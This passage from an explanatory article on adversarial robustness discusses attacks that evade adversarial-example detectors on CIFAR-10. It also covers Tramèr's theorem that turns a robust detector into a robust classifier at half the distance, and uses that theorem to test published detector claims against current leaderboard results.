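Much of that gain seems to have come from the attack's poor optimisation. Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' code and their trained models on CIFAR-10, and chose a random wrong label as the target for each image. The table shows how often the network assigned the target label and the detector accepted the image. The success rate in the original evaluation was at most 13% at a budget of 0.01.

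| ℓ∞ budget | Method | 5% of ordinary images rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Orthogonal | 37% | 16% |
| 0.01 | Selective | 83% | 44% |
| 8/255 | Orthogonal | 100% | 72% |
| 8/255 | Selective | 100% | 87% |

A budget of 8/255 limits the ℓ2 change to 1.7, about a third of what the earlier attack needed. Even a defender who rejected half of all ordinary images would have stopped only a minority of these attacks. Sperl and colleagues confirmed the results.

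The simpler selective method did better here, but the orthogonal method did better against Honeypot, a defence that plants a weakness in the classifier and checks for activations that match it. At a budget of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 50%, the orthogonal method succeeded 93% of the time and the selective one 50.5%. An evaluator should therefore try both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

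Defenders can respond by training the detector on images optimised to fool it, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes.

### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

An evaluator can also judge whether a claim is plausible before writing an attack. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance d can be turned into a classifier robust at distance d/2.

Here a detector means the whole system, which either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on an image x at distance d if it labels x correctly and, for every image within d of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier handles an input x′ as follows:

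1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any image within d/2 of x′ that it accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most d/2 to make x′. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because every label the detector gives within d of x is correct. If the detector rejects x′, the search is certain to find an accepted image within d/2 of x′, because x is one. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most d/2 from x′ and therefore at most d from x, so its label is also correct.

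Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Anyone could write this classifier down, but the search it requires would make it far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each, which gives about 10^2931 possible images. Nobody knows a reliable shortcut for this search when the detector is a neural network.

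Tramèr also proved the converse, that a defender can turn a classifier robust at d/2 into a detector robust at d. The detector rejects any input within d/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This construction also needs an impractical search.

### The case of 8/255 and 4/255

Suppose someone claims that a new detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting both correct labels and rejected attacks as successes. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr made this comparison in 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so such a claim implied an 11-point breakthrough in robust classification, which the detector's designers had probably not noticed.

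The comparison is closer now. In July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench had an accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on unaltered images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures. The 2021 classifier lost 20 percentage points between 4/255 and 10/255, or about 3.3 points for each step of 1/255. At that rate, the current leader would score roughly 88% at 4/255. A claim of 90% would therefore be near the limit of current classifiers, and a claim of 95% would still be well beyond it.

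There is reason to treat the new benchmark with care. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the underlying network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It scored 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The theorem needs no extra training data, so it would be much more surprising if a detector trained on the 50,000 original images implied an equally good classifier.

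The other reason is that the last 1.57 points come from a method that masks gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) replaces activations close to their channel's average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and tested for it on a smaller network. The method gained 2.3 points there, and an adaptive attack removed only 0.3 of them. The method also showed an improvement against an attack that doesn't use gradients. The 1.57-point gain may be real, but 73.71%, the figure without it, is safer.

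A detector tested at 16/255 needs no estimate, because half of that is 8/255, the leaderboard's own budget. Any claim above about 75% would beat the best classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would correctly label only about 90% of the images altered to fool their network at 8/255, because some of the changes make the picture look like something else. They base that estimate on labels from three members of the research team.

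### Past claims under the same comparison

Tramèr applied the theorem to fourteen published detectors. He estimated each one's robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves 56%. Twelve of the fourteen implied a classifier better than any that existed, including all of these:

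| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, ℓ2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

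Five years of progress have not made the two ℓ∞ claims plausible. The Mahalanobis figure implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the current leader reaches 75.28% at a smaller perturbation of 8/255. The NIC figure implies 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the leader's accuracy on unaltered images.

Most of these designers had measured detection of a few fixed attacks and never claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr argues that anyone who reads their results as robustness against all attacks is also accepting that such a breakthrough has happened. However, a detector can pass this comparison and still be vulnerable. *The Odds are Odd* implied a robust accuracy of only 66% at 4/255, below the best classifier's 79%, yet an attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

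### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out a fast, robust detector, because such a detector would imply only a slow robust classifier, which might be possible even if a fast one is not. Tramèr doubts that a slow one is possible, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation at classification time into robustness. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that a lack of data limits robustness. He presents this as evidence separate from the proof.

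Rejecting inputs can also improve robustness at the same perturbation size. If a classifier is robust on 88% of images at 4/255 and 75% at 8/255, the converse theorem allows a detector that is robust on 88% at 8/255. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a practical detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with 37% at 8/255.

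The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size d/2 never add up to more than d. The usual measure for stickers and patches, the size of the altered area, lacks this property because two small patches in opposite corners do not fit inside one patch of twice the size. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to patch detectors.

Finally, the theorem counts a detector as beaten on an image if even one alteration within the budget would work, whether or not an attacker could find it. An attacker who has never seen the detector, or who gets only a few attempts before the operator locks them out, may well fail to find one. A detector can be useful against such attackers without implying a breakthrough, provided its designers specify the attacker and test the detector against the best attack that attacker could run.
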